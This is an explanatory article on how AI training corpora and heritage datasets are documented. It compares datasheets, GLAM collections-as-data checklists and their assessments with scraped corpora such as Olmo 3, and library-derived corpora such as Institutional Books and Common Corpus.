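# Documenting what AI models are trained on: datasheets, heritage checklists and scraped corpora

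## Heritage datasets, training corpora and datasheets

Training data is the material a machine-learning model derives its behaviour from. For a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that material is mostly text. Documenting it means recording what it contains, where it came from and what people did to it before training. Galleries, libraries, archives and museums (GLAM institutions) have long kept such records of their holdings in catalogues and inventories, and many now publish digitised holdings as datasets. AI developers collect data on a far larger scale, mostly by scraping, which means copying web pages automatically without anyone choosing them individually. The leading companies disclose little about what they collect. A model's training corpus is all the data used in any stage of its training. Developers measure text corpora in tokens, which are words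 or pieces of words.

### From shelf to dataset

A library selects books when it acquires them and again when it decides which to scan. Harvard Library began digitising volumes with Google Books in 2006. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard Law School Library, turned the scans into a dataset nearly twenty years later. The team retrieved files for 1,004,977 of the 1,075,899 volumes Google listed. It could not establish what had happened to the rest, but suspects that Google never scanned some of them.

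Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts scanned pages into text. It works well on plain prose but badly on tables, graphs and sheet music. Google had already run OCR on about 394 million pages. Two automatic measures of the text's quality both averaged about 88, but they differed by ten points for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, and the team could not fully explain why. The team published both scores for each volume so that users can set their own quality threshold.

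Before the books were scanned, Harvard had given every volume a barcode and a bibliographic record. By the team's criteria, only 68% of the records supplied a usable publication date. The barcodes were more useful because HathiTrust, a digital library that keeps a copy of Harvard's scans, identifies them by the same numbers, so the team could look up each volume's copyright status automatically. HathiTrust listed 983,510 volumes as in the public domain or under an equivalent dedication and 16,902 as in copyright. The status of another 75,353 was unknown. The team kept only the first group and dropped the few volumes without text, which left 983,004 volumes, or 242 billion tokens.

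It also found 41,366 volumes whose text nearly duplicated another volume's. It kept them in the dataset and listed their barcodes. At launch, anyone could access the metadata (the descriptive records), but to get the text, users had to give their contact details and then accept a noncommercial licence. The page images were withheld for the time being.

### From crawl to corpus

A developer starts with pages collected by a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and stores copies. The developer can run its own crawler or download free snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that crawls the web roughly once a month. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages.

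What happens next is usually a company secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, describes it in detail in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its language model of that name. The institute began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which came to 252.6 billion documents. After extracting the readable text from the web code, it applied a chain of crude filters:

- a blocklist of spam and adult sites;
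- limits on a document's length, symbols and internal repetition;
- a classifier that kept only English.

These removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. The institute then removed duplicates in three passes. The first deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents. The second deleted near-copies, such as the same article on several sites under different headers, and the third cut long passages that recurred across the collection. This left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the original number.

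Other developers follow the same steps, though not always in the same order. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset built from web snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Removing exact copies near the start of the process reduced it from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, reports a similar sequence for the model's web data, with language models as an extra quality filter.

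Mixing is the last step and the one that differs most from what a library does. The Olmo team sorted its web documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. It then trained many very small models on different mixtures of sources and topics, measured how each did on a set of test tasks, and calculated which mixture should score best. The chosen mixture contains about three times as much code as the original pool, because the team repeated material that helped. Of the final 5.93 trillion tokens, web pages make up 76%, academic PDFs nearly 14%, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. That last share resulted from the test scores and the amount of text available, not from anyone's decision about how much an encyclopedia deserved.

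Commercial developers also use sources that no crawler can reach. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), which EU law requires of model providers, lists text from Common Crawl, pages from the company's own crawler, material from partners and other third parties, and conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings. It also lists synthetic data (text and other material generated by AI models) and work that OpenAI commissioned from experienced professionals. The text alone exceeds ten trillion tokens, at least forty times the Harvard release.

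Library books do end up in such corpora. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, name three models whose makers used the Harvard dataset. One is TypewriterLM, a model of pre-1913 English, which got 97.7% of its initial training text from the dataset. They also report that the usual methods for processing web text work poorly on books. An English-only filter would discard half of the collection, and deleting every repeated passage leaves gaps in books. Many pipelines also remove title pages, footnotes and indexes, which help readers identify the text. Their own version of the dataset therefore marks each paragraph's language and its duplicates elsewhere, and lets users decide what to remove. The team did remove page numbers and running headers, because these become noise once the page breaks are gone, but the unaltered text remains available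 in the earlier release.

### Collections as data

Libraries call this practice collections as data, which means releasing digitised collections in a form that people can process by computer as well as read. It took shape at a forum in Santa Barbara, California, in March 2017. The team behind the Always Already Computational project then drew on what the forum's participants had produced to write *The Santa Barbara Statement on Collections as Data* (2017). The statement's ten principles include open access by default, explicit terms of use, and public documentation of provenance, which is the record of where an item came from, who held it and what was done to it. The team also wanted collection keepers to admit what is missing, because a very large collection can look complete when it is not.

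A second meeting, in April 2023, led to a revision by Padilla, Scates Kettler and colleagues (2023), the *Vancouver Statement on Collections-as-Data*. The organisers at Collections as Data gave two reasons for it, the spread of AI and growing concern over data sovereignty (a community's authority over data about itself). The revision replaced openness by default with wide access "within the bounds of ethical, legal, and community expectations" and added an eleventh principle, on AI. Padilla and colleagues warn that collections may end up in training sets, and that their keepers should guard against improper use and "detrimental loss of context". The National Library of the Netherlands has gone further and restricted the use of its collections for training commercial AI, according to LIBER Europe's *Collections as Data*, a guide for research libraries.

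Principles of this kind don't specify what a librarian should write down. An eleven-item checklist and a documentation template for heritage collections, both from 2023, were meant to settle this. The template adapts a form that machine-learning researchers devised for their own datasets.

### The datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) introduced datasheets for machine learning datasets, which a dataset's makers write by answering a standard set of questions. In the electronics industry, every component, however simple, comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no equivalent, and engineers could use a dataset knowing almost nothing about how it was made. Gebru and colleagues posted a first draft in March 2018 and published the final article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing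 magazine, in December 2021. They present the datasheet as a means of communication between dataset creators and users.

The fifty questions fall into seven groups, which roughly follow a dataset's life.

| Group | Questions | Examples, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Why did the creators make the dataset? Who paid for it? |
| Composition | 15 | Is it complete, or a sample of something larger? Could someone identify individuals from it? |
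| Collection process | 11 | How did the creators acquire the data? Did the people concerned consent? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Did the creators keep the raw data as well? |
| Uses | 5 | For which tasks should nobody use it? |
| Distribution | 6 | Under what licence will others receive it? Do third parties restrict any of the content? |
| Maintenance | 7 | Who looks after it? Will older versions stay available? |

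Datasheets are meant to help both a dataset's users and its creators. Users can judge from the answers whether the dataset suits their task. Creators are supposed to benefit from writing the answers, which should make them reflect on their assumptions and on possible harms. Gebru and colleagues therefore want creators to read most of the questions before they collect any data, and to change their plans if the questions expose a problem. A developer who downloads a web snapshot from 2013 is too late to change how the data was collected.

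The team tested the questions for about two years. It wrote sample datasheets for two well-known datasets made by others, and had to mark some answers as unknown for one of them, a set of film reviews. Product teams at two large American technology companies also tried the form. Based on their experience, the team reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no. On lawyers' advice, it also replaced questions about compliance with regulations with factual ones, so that engineers would not have to give a legal opinion.

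Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets have limits. They write that some of the questions suit academics who release a dataset for public research and are "less relevant for product teams creating internal datasets for training proprietary models", a description that fits the corpora behind most commercial language models fairly well. They also don't intend anyone to automate the answers, because the exercise is meant to make a dataset's creators reflect. Software can still handle tasks such as counting the documents. They concede that datasheets take time to write and that the format poorly suits datasets that keep changing.

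The datasheet questions about notice, consent and the withdrawal of consent apply only to datasets that relate to people. Gebru and colleagues count any text that people wrote as relating to people, so by their definition these questions, the most demanding part of the form, apply to nearly every web corpus.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, still recommends that organisations require a datasheet before admitting any training dataset to their registries.

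### Release and disclosure

Outsiders can check a description of a dataset only if they can access the data, however the developer gathered it. Harvard published its dataset along with a datasheet, so anyone who doubts its count of near-duplicates can accept the licence, download the text and count again. Most of the Olmo 3 corpus was scraped, but outsiders can check descriptions of it too, because the Allen Institute released its training mixture (strictly, a reconstruction of what it sampled during training).

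When a corpus is closed, outsiders have to rely on the developer's description of what is in it. That description may be brief. In its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is much more detailed, with size ranges, types of source and the name of its crawler, but a novelist could not use it to find out whether her book is in the corpus.

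Release, then, means handing over the data with its documentation, while disclosure means stating facts about data that the developer keeps. Disclosure also has different readers. Nobody outside OpenAI is deciding whether to train a model on GPT-5.5's corpus, so the datasheet's second audience, prospective users of the data, is largely gone. The remaining readers, such as policy makers, journalists and the people whose data is in the corpus, are ones Gebru and colleagues mention only after their two main audiences. These readers want to know different things from prospective users, and they can't check the answers against the data.

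How much of the documentation that heritage institutions expect for a released collection can a developer provide for a scraped corpus that stays closed?

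## What the heritage checklists ask, and how collections score

Candela, Gabriëls and colleagues (2023) designed the eleven-item checklist in *A Checklist to Publish Collections as Data in GLAM Institutions* with small and medium-sized institutions in mind. These institutions often lack the money, staff or technical skills to work out their own method. An institution answers each item with yes or no. A library can use the list to plan a new dataset or to assess one it has already released.

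### The eleven items

| Item | What satisfies it |
|---|---|
| 1. Licence for unrestricted reuse | A public-domain mark, a waiver of all rights (CC0), or a licence that requires only credit (CC BY) |
| 2. Suggested citation | A preferred wording, ideally with a permanent identifier such as a DOI, or an article about the dataset that users can cite |
| 3. Documentation | A website, README file, tutorial or blog post about the dataset |
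| 4. Public platform | Bulk download from a site such as Zenodo, GitHub or Hugging Face, or from the institution's own |
| 5. Examples of use | Notebooks of runnable code, tutorials, prototypes or research articles |
| 6. Structure | Consistent folders and file names, for instance separate folders for text and images |
| 7. Machine-readable metadata | A description of the dataset itself in a standard vocabulary, such as Dublin Core or the Data Catalog Vocabulary (DCAT) |
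| 8. Collaborative platform | An entry on a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikidata |
| 9. API | An interface through which other programs can request the data |
| 10. Portal page | A web page that presents the dataset, with links and contact details |
| 11. Terms of use | A statement of conditions, for instance on copyright, liability and access |

Most of these items concern getting access to a dataset and being allowed to reuse it. The list covers provenance only under documentation, which Candela and colleagues say "may include" details of the original sources and of any cleaning. A library could therefore tick the documentation item with a text file that explains only the folder names. The list also has no item on what is missing from a collection or on harm to the people in it, though Candela and colleagues name ethical issues and data quality as possible additions to a later version.

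Institutions may skip items that don't suit them, and two Belgian libraries did. KU Leuven Libraries used the list to prepare six datasets for a hackathon in March 2023. It dropped the examples of use and the collaborative platform because participants were supposed to explore the material for themselves. It put the terms of use in the event's code of conduct and avoided licensing problems by including only works in the public domain. It used a portal open only to the university's staff and students instead of a public platform.

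KBR, the Royal Library of Belgium, planned a data platform around the checklist but postponed the API to a follow-up project. Its team found some items hard to interpret. At first they couldn't tell the public platform from the portal page, and they debated what "machine-readable" meant and whether metadata for human readers counted. Since librarians working closely with the checklist had these questions, two assessors could easily score the same dataset differently.

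### A literature review and a survey

Candela and colleagues drew the items from published guidelines, research on data quality, institutions' strategies and existing datasets. They also ran an online survey from 10 to 30 October 2022 and received 43 responses. Of these, 26 came from the United States, 14 from Europe and one from Asia, and two were anonymous. More than half of respondents had little experience of preparing collections as data, and only two had felt very well informed when they started.

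Respondents had struggled most with preparing the data, deciding on a structure, and licensing. Poor OCR text and inconsistent catalogue records made preparation harder. Respondents most wanted examples of how others had done it, and the checklist accordingly has items on structure and examples.

Any institution could choose to answer the survey, so it can't show how common these problems are across the sector. It also came late in the process. The team presented a preliminary checklist at a webinar on 25 October, five days before the survey closed, so the answers could confirm and refine items the team had already drafted.

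### Six collections, mostly ticks

To try out the checklist, Candela and colleagues applied it to one dataset from each of six institutions.

| Institution | Dataset | Score out of 11 | Missing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Library | Digitised books, 18th–19th century | 11 | None |
| Miguel de Cervantes Virtual Library | Main catalogue | 11 | None |
| Library of Congress | 39,526 stereograph cards (paired photographs) | 10 | Collaborative platform |
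| National Library of Scotland | First eight editions of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 9 | Collaborative platform, API |
| Meemoo | Art in Flanders, over 20,000 images | 8 | Examples of use, collaborative platform, API |
| Royal Danish Library | Digitised newspapers | 8 | Suggested citation, examples of use, machine-readable metadata |

Together the six datasets earned 57 of 66 possible ticks, or 86%. The way the team chose the institutions made a high score likely. All six institutions belonged to the International GLAM Labs Community, a network of heritage institutions that experiment with digital collections, and wanted to adopt the collections-as-data principles. They also had to offer content under open licences already, which is the first item on the checklist.

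The assessors also had ties to the datasets. Five of the six institutions employed people who had helped write the checklist, and Candela had co-written an earlier article on the sixth dataset, the Cervantes catalogue. The checklist article fairly describes the exercise as a proof of concept. It shows that people who know a dataset well can fill in the form, but not how an average museum would score.

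Some ticks also conflict with the accompanying text. Candela and colleagues write that all the datasets provide machine-readable metadata, but their table has no tick for the Royal Danish Library. Their list of Wikidata entries includes the National Library of Scotland, which has no tick for a collaborative platform, and omits the Danish library, which has one. They mention that some entries describe projects or notebooks rather than datasets, which may explain the Scottish result.

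All six institutions have a tick for documentation, but the tick doesn't show how much each has done. For three of them, including meemoo, the documentation consists of a website. The Library of Congress adds a README file, a cover sheet on the collection behind the data, and a processing plan that covers provenance, preprocessing and possible risks to people and communities. The British Library goes further and attaches datasheets in the style of Gebru and colleagues.

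### Four labels for Art in Flanders

Meemoo, a heritage organisation in Ghent, has a tick for the licence item although part of its dataset, Art in Flanders, is in copyright. The dataset holds images of paintings, sculptures, archaeological finds and design objects from Flemish museums and other institutions. When meemoo reviewed the rights information, it found records that contradicted themselves. One painting was in the public domain because its maker had died more than seventy years earlier, but its metadata had a CC0 waiver, which makes sense only if somebody still has rights to waive. The photograph of the painting also had a copyright notice in the photographer's name.

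Sculptures and other three-dimensional objects caused the most trouble, because the artist may hold copyright in the object and the photographer may claim a new copyright in the picture. A photograph of a medieval statue can therefore be in copyright even though the statue is not. Some owners also restrict the use of reproductions of their works, even after copyright in the works has expired.

Meemoo considered giving each of these images two labels, one for the object and one for the photograph. It also thought of asking the photographers to waive their rights. In the end it chose a single label, because users need less knowledge to understand one label and are less likely to misread it. If the object is in copyright, the image gets the "in copyright" label, even when the photographer has agreed to an open licence. If the object is in the public domain, the label depends on what the photographer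 agreed to. The new policy has four labels:

- **Public Domain Mark**, for images of flat works in the public domain;
- **CC0**, for images of three-dimensional works in the public domain;
- **No copyright – contractual restrictions**, for images of public-domain works whose owners limit their use;
- **In copyright**, for images of works still under copyright.

Most of the images carry the Public Domain Mark or CC0, and anyone may reuse them freely. Users have to accept terms before they can download images labelled as having contractual restrictions, because the label itself has no legal force. In 2023 meemoo was still renegotiating with owners and clearing the rights in photographs taken under older contracts. For new photographs, it had decided to write the widest possible waiver into the contract.

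Whether Art in Flanders deserves its tick depends on how one reads the checklist item. It calls for a licence that allows reuse "without restrictions", which two of the four labels don't permit. Candela and colleagues soften this to "as few restrictions as possible" when they discuss the case, and meemoo does well by that standard. A count of images under each label would be more useful to a prospective user than either verdict. Because each image has a single label, someone who wants to use one marked "in copyright" can't tell whether the photographer has already agreed or whether they need two permissions.

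Meemoo could sort its images this way only because it could find out who had made each object, who had photographed it and what the contracts allowed. Sorting about 20,000 images was still slow.

### The heritage datasheet

A datasheet can record details that a ticked box on a checklist leaves out. In 2022 two expert communities at Europeana, which runs a shared platform for Europe's digitised heritage, set up a working group to adapt the datasheet of Gebru and colleagues. *Datasheets for Digital Cultural Heritage Datasets* (Alkemade, Claeyssens and colleagues, 2023) explains that heritage data needed its own version because few heritage collections were created with computers in mind, and many result from choices that people made over centuries for their own reasons.

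Alkemade and colleagues compare such a dataset to a ziggurat, the stepped tower of ancient Mesopotamia. The wide base is the small part of past culture that survives in institutions. Curators selected some of it item by item, but they also took over whole collections that private owners had put together, sometimes centuries earlier. Digitisation adds another step. Institutions may scan an item to protect a fragile original, share a rare one or supply a research project.

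This can skew a dataset. For example, libraries digitised newspapers early because the paper was deteriorating, so a historian who counts words in an early newspaper dataset may partly be measuring which newspapers were deteriorating. Alkemade and colleagues consider it usually problematic to claim that a heritage dataset is representative, because nobody knows everything that once existed. They recommend describing each layer of selection instead.

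The form, Alkemade, Claeyssens and colleagues' *Template* (2023), keeps most of the original datasheet's main headings and adds several more. Under "Digitisation Pipeline", respondents explain why the institution digitised the material, how it chose what to scan and how that choice changed the collection. Another heading covers the standard vocabularies that cataloguers used. Provenance also has a heading, but the prompt under it is a single sentence that mentions "rights, licences and other obligations" and leaves respondents to decide whether to trace previous owners.

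The template credits an earlier checklist for its digitisation heading and part of its provenance heading. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (Lee, 2022) is for people starting a machine-learning project with heritage data. Lee argues that existing guidance mostly addressed whole organisations and offered little to practitioners. The project team answers the checklist's guiding questions during the project and can publish the answers with the results. Lee tried the questions on existing projects, including Newspaper Navigator, Lee's own tool for browsing pictures extracted from digitised American newspapers. Lee's checklist covers what people do with a collection after its release, which the eleven-item list barely covers.

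**Versions.** Many heritage datasets grow as scanning continues, so a datasheet written for one release can be wrong about the next. The template has space for a version number or dates, and for the policy on how the dataset grows. Alkemade and colleagues want datasheets to be updated as the data changes and to give a contact for corrections. They let each institution decide whether to keep one datasheet for all versions or write a new one for each.

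**No altering the record.** If a collection contains far more writing by men than by women, a machine-learning engineer might drop some of the men's texts or repeat some of the women's. Alkemade and colleagues think institutions should not alter historical records this way, and should instead describe the imbalance in the datasheet and put it in context. They welcome efforts to uncover people whom the archives have neglected. They also want institutions to add better OCR text when it becomes available, so the rule covers the historical records but not the machine-read text made from them. Olmo 3's developers repeated the material that raised test scores, but they were building a training mixture and had no historical record to preserve.

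Machine-learning researchers want statistics, while many humanities scholars distrust numbers taken out of their social context. Alkemade and colleagues don't set a minimum set of metrics for every dataset, because they think heritage collections differ too much. For example, they advise describing sensitive content in prose rather than reducing it to a count of contentious words per page. But they say datasets prepared specifically for machine learning should come with basic statistics, an account of what the institution did and didn't digitise, measures of OCR quality and warnings about the risks of training on the data.

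Even these are recommendations, because the template is modular and respondents decide which questions to answer. That makes sense for a form that has to suit both medieval manuscripts and web archives, but when a question is left unanswered, readers can't tell whether it was irrelevant or awkward to answer.

### Thirteen collections in 2025

Alkemade and colleagues write that heritage institutions know how to document gaps and layers of selection, and regard doing so as part of their professional ethics. A later study suggests that few do this when they release data. In *Exploring the adoption of collections as data in the GLAM context*, Dişli, Gabriëls and colleagues (2025) assessed thirteen datasets on sixteen aspects. These aspects came from the checklist, the heritage datasheet and other guidance, including the FAIR principles (data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable)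 and the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics).

| Datasets that met the aspect, out of 13 | Aspect |
|---|---|
| 13 | Documentation |
| 12 | Machine-readable file format |
| 11 | Licence |
| 10 | Examples of use |
| 9 | Terms of use; metadata standards |
| 8 | Machine-readable metadata; API |
| 7 | Accuracy |
| 6 | Suggested citation |
| 5 | Permanent identifier |
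| 4 | Information on reuse and impact; collaborative platform |
| 2 | Known limitations |
| 1 | Discussion of bias; legal, moral or community rights beyond the licence |

All thirteen datasets have documentation, but only one dataset's documentation discusses bias and only two datasets' documentation describes the data's limitations. The study again counts provenance as part of documentation, along with the reasons for selection and the source of the data, so the presence of documentation doesn't show how thoroughly any institution traced its material. Dişli and colleagues conclude that the datasets largely comply with the FAIR principles but need more work to meet the CARE principles.

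The datasets met 53% of the aspects on average, whereas the six institutions met 86% of the checklist items in 2023. Harder questions account for part of the drop. The datasets earned only 8 of a possible 52 ticks for bias, limitations, impact and rights, none of which has an item in the checklist. Leaving those four out raises the average only to 65%, so these datasets also did worse on more familiar matters such as citation. The Cervantes Virtual Library, which had a perfect score in 2023, met eleven of the sixteen aspects, missing the four harder ones and a permanent identifier.

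These results also probably make the sector look better than it is. Dişli and colleagues chose openly licensed datasets from institutions' lab websites and research repositories, and deliberately included some with a reputation for good practice. Four of the six authors had also worked on the checklist. Two of the datasets have no tick for a licence, although all were supposedly openly licensed. Thirteen datasets are too few for precise percentages, but information about bias and limitations is too rare for scoring errors to explain.

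The highest score, twelve out of sixteen, went to a dataset of metadata from the Alter Realkatalog, a catalogue of the Berlin State Library. It is also the only dataset in the study with a discussion of bias. *Write it Down!* (2025), a conference presentation by the group behind the heritage datasheet, cites it as an example of the template in use. The example shows that a template with a question about bias can lead dataset creators to discuss it. But this is a favourable case, because Jörg Lehmann, who co-wrote the template, works at the library and helped to produce the dataset.

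### The workflow and the second template

The workflow that grew out of the checklist shares the gaps that Dişli and colleagues found. *A Workflow to publish Collections as Data* (Candela, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) adapts the checklist for the common European data space for cultural heritage, an infrastructure through which institutions share their data. The steps are listed under the same title in the SSH Open Marketplace, an online directory for researchers in the humanities and social sciences. The workflow has ten steps instead of eleven because it combines the licence with the terms of use. The other steps cover the same topics as the checklist, and institutions can still choose which to follow and in what order. The introduction refers to the CARE principles, but none of the steps deals specifically with bias, limitations or provenance. The published workflow is still the first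 version, and a second is under community review.

The datasheet has changed more. On 1 December 2025, Europeana announced a second version of the template, designed for both human readers and software. According to *Write it Down!*, the working group is matching the template's fields to DCAT, a vocabulary many data portals use, so that portals can read datasheets automatically. It is also aligning the template with data-envelopes, a format for machine-readable descriptions of heritage datasets.

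The group's plans include a "core" of fields common to most heritage collections, with additional profiles for research data and for AI. In 2023, Alkemade and colleagues left every question optional. A shared core would make datasheets easier to compare and omissions easier to notice, provided institutions treat it as compulsory.

Someone still has to write the datasheets, and the working group is developing software to help. The 2026 work plan of Europeana's research community includes a call for institutions to create datasheets. The community requested €1,000 for the call.

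## The case for building training corpora as archives build collections

Most of the important choices about a dataset have already been made by the time somebody fills in a datasheet. In *Lessons from Archives* (2019), Eun Seo Jo of Stanford University and Timnit Gebru, who had led the work on datasheets the year before, argue that machine learning should copy archives at an earlier stage, when archivists decide what to collect. They argue that collecting records of people and their culture is skilled work with its own ethics, and that machine learning needs specialists who do it full time.

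### How an archive chooses

Jo and Gebru place data collection methods on a scale from laissez-faire to interventionist. Web crawling is at the laissez-faire end, because researchers take whatever a site offers. Jo and Gebru counted at least seven papers on Twitter, five more on social media text and nine on online news at a 2019 computational linguistics conference, judging by their titles. In such work, researchers choose the source first, and the dataset covers whoever happens to use it.

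Even a complete record of the past would reflect its inequality, such as the lack of women presidents in many countries. The record is also incomplete, because some people have no internet access, others avoid having their faces photographed, and officials sometimes destroy files, as the Gestapo did at the end of the Second World War. Reweighting a dataset changes the proportions of what is in it but can't add what nobody collected. Jo and Gebru therefore want people to intervene before the data is collected.

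From an interview with archivists at the Hoover Archives in Stanford, they set out how such intervention works:

1. A mission statement names the subjects or groups that the archive exists to document.
2. A collection policy turns the mission into rules about what to look for, where to look and what to leave out.
3. At appraisal, curators judge whether a particular set of papers fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic and what it may be worth to later generations.
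4. During processing, staff go through the folders or single documents, index them, and discard items that are irrelevant or too private.

Committees handle the first two stages, curators and processing staff handle the other two, and they all record their decisions as they go. An archivist who has had to justify accepting a collection has already written down where it came from and why the archive wanted it, so making the decision produces much of the documentation. A developer who documents a crawl afterwards may have to invent reasons for choices that nobody consciously made.

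Community archives, in which a group keeps its own records, offer an example for handling consent. Mukurtu, a platform for Indigenous communities, lets people upload material, describe it in their own terms, flag what is sensitive and decide who may see or share it. Jo and Gebru suggest that machine-learning projects give contributors similar options instead of a fixed list of labels that researchers drew up.

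Careful collecting is expensive, which favours rich institutions. Libraries responded by forming consortia to share costs and holdings, and more than 170 belonged to an international coalition by 2003. Jo and Gebru recommend consortia for training data too, but admit that library consortia produced committees, delays and new imbalances between richer and poorer members. They also acknowledge that technology companies may not want to share data they profit from.

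Archivists also answer to codes of ethics that their employers didn't write. An archivist who breaks a code can lose membership of a professional body, and ethics panels judge complaints case by case. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that archives have found no foolproof way to enforce these codes. The threat of expulsion works only on people who make a career of collecting, and few people in machine learning do.

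Jo and Gebru try out the approach on WebText, the corpus behind OpenAI's early model GPT-2. OpenAI had gathered about eight million documents by following links posted on Reddit that got at least three net upvotes. Jo and Gebru first draft a mission statement for WebText that openly describes this method and its limits. They then draft one for a companion dataset of American English that rarely reaches the internet. Its targets would include older people, rural areas and immigrant neighbourhoods. Staff would look for existing community archives, send out recording kits and collect oral histories, and committees would rule on sensitive material.

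They don't estimate what this would cost or how much text it would yield. They say further study is needed to learn whether archival methods work at the scale of machine learning. They also concede that selective collecting gives power to the people who select, though they think several layers of reviewers are safer than one engineer.

### Documentation debt

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites Jo and Gebru on the resources that data collection deserves, and adds a limit on dataset size. Developers incur "documentation debt" when a dataset is both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. To avoid this, the paper proposes that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much data as they can thoroughly document within that budget.

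The argument for the limit begins with the claim that a larger web corpus is not necessarily more diverse. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can narrow a corpus further. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them about sex. This removes pornography, but also pages on which gay and transgender people write about themselves.

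Models trained on such text pick up its prejudices. Testing the finished model will reveal only some of them, because testers have to know in advance which groups and insults to test for. Developers therefore need to know what is in the data. Bender and colleagues conclude that if developers can't find out, they should have collected less.

The conclusion depends on how badly late documentation fails, and their own evidence on this supports both sides. Researchers who later examined GPT-2's training data found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums Reddit had banned. This documentation was useful despite being late, but it came only after the model was in use, as the argument would predict.

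Bender and colleagues don't define "thoroughly" either, and the limit depends heavily on the definition. One person spending a minute on each document would need about 67 working years for WebText alone. If software does the counting and classifying and people read only samples, the same budget covers many more documents, but the documentation describes the corpus as a whole, not its individual items.

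### Volunteers and the ROOTS corpus

BigScience, a year-long international research workshop, tried to build a large corpus on something like these principles. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the result, 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages, which BigScience used to train its model BLOOM. Participants proposed and documented sources in languages they knew, and these sources supplied 62% of the text. The other 38% came from a web crawl that the project filtered with the help of native speakers. A separate working group planned a governance system in which rights holders, data hosts and those training models on the data would share decisions. BigScience released a large part of the corpus, but not all.

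ROOTS had a mission, and people who knew the languages helped choose the sources. But the choice of languages still depended mostly on which volunteers were available, so a language with none had little chance of inclusion.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable account of ROOTS, classing it as mostly crawled text, not all of it under permissive licences. The two accounts are compatible because many of the sources the participants chose were websites, and a volunteer could judge a news site to be good without obtaining a licence to use its text.

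### Two corpora from library holdings

More recent projects have started from material that libraries had already selected. Harvard's Institutional Books consists entirely of library holdings. Common Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues built mainly at the French company Pleias, combines heritage texts with government documents, scientific articles, code, Wikipedia and other open sources.

| | Institutional Books | Common Corpus |
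|---|---|---|
| Items | 983,004 volumes | 517 million documents |
| Tokens | 242 billion | 2 trillion, including 886 billion from cultural heritage |
| Languages | About 250; half of the volumes are mainly in English | Nine with over 10 billion tokens each; English has 48% of all tokens |
| Evidence of rights | HathiTrust's status for each volume | Licence data, the holding institution's word, or the age of the work |
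| Metadata | Catalogue data, OCR scores, languages, likely duplicates, rights status | Source link and licence for most documents, language, collection, year |
| Text | OCR output as received, with a cleaned version in five languages | OCR output after software corrected errors and replaced personal details |

Common Corpus shows the benefits of collections as data. Much of its heritage portion comes from bulk releases by libraries, such as 150 billion tokens of American newspapers from the Library of Congress and 21 billion tokens of European newspapers from Europeana. Langlais and colleagues write that such releases made their work considerably simpler. Where an institution offered no bulk release, they had to extract texts source by source, as they did with about two million books from the Internet Archive.

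The metadata in library catalogues turned out to be less complete than its reputation suggests. Cargnelutti and colleagues found subject information for only 43% of Harvard's volumes and a genre for 10%. They trained a classifier on the volumes that had usable subject data, and it assigned nearly every book to one of twenty broad subjects. It agreed with the existing classification for 978 of 1,000 test records. The team warns that this agreement shows only how well the classifier learned the cataloguers' habits, and that no librarian has reviewed the results volume by volume.

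The dataset does separate these guesses from the catalogue. A suffix on each field's name shows whether the data came from the original collection, the team's analysis, or an outside source such as HathiTrust, so a user who distrusts the classifier can ignore its output. Very few scraped corpora could offer the same choice, because they started without a catalogue.

HathiTrust's public-domain category includes books that are free of copyright only in the United States. Cargnelutti and colleagues think the risk is fairly low, but they leave users to check the law in other countries. Langlais and colleagues had to deal with the copyright laws of many countries. Where they could, they relied on established institutions' judgments of copyright status. Otherwise, they added 70 years to the author's date of death or, for American authors, 95 years to the date of publication.

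The team chose 1884 as the cut-off date for newspapers and anonymous works. The rule allows seventy years for the rest of the author's life and another seventy for the copyright to expire, which leads to 2024. It should therefore admit works from before 1884, and most of the paper applies it that way, but the appendix on rights gives the rule as "All publications after 1884". This is almost certainly a slip, but it is awkward because other people are supposed to use the appendix to check the team's decisions.

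Cargnelutti and colleagues removed just under 1% of the characters from their OCR text, and they supply the original alongside the cleaned version. Langlais and colleagues changed their texts more. Their correction model usually reproduces the page accurately, but on badly damaged text it can act as a "synthetic rewriting tool". They also replaced telephone numbers, email addresses and similar details with realistic made-up ones, and used a classifier to filter harmful language out of the historical texts.

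These changes make sense for training data. Placeholder tags would teach a model a format that real text doesn't have, and few developers want a chatbot that repeats the racial views of an 1850s newspaper. But a historian would have to go back to the source before quoting the altered text, which the source links in Common Corpus make possible for most documents. The heritage datasheet's rule against altering the historical record would also forbid at least the filtering.

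Duplicates are a smaller worry. Early experiments found very few in Common Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues attribute to institutions' reluctance to digitise the same text twice. That explanation may be optimistic for a corpus drawn from dozens of libraries, since Harvard alone had tens of thousands of near-duplicate volumes.

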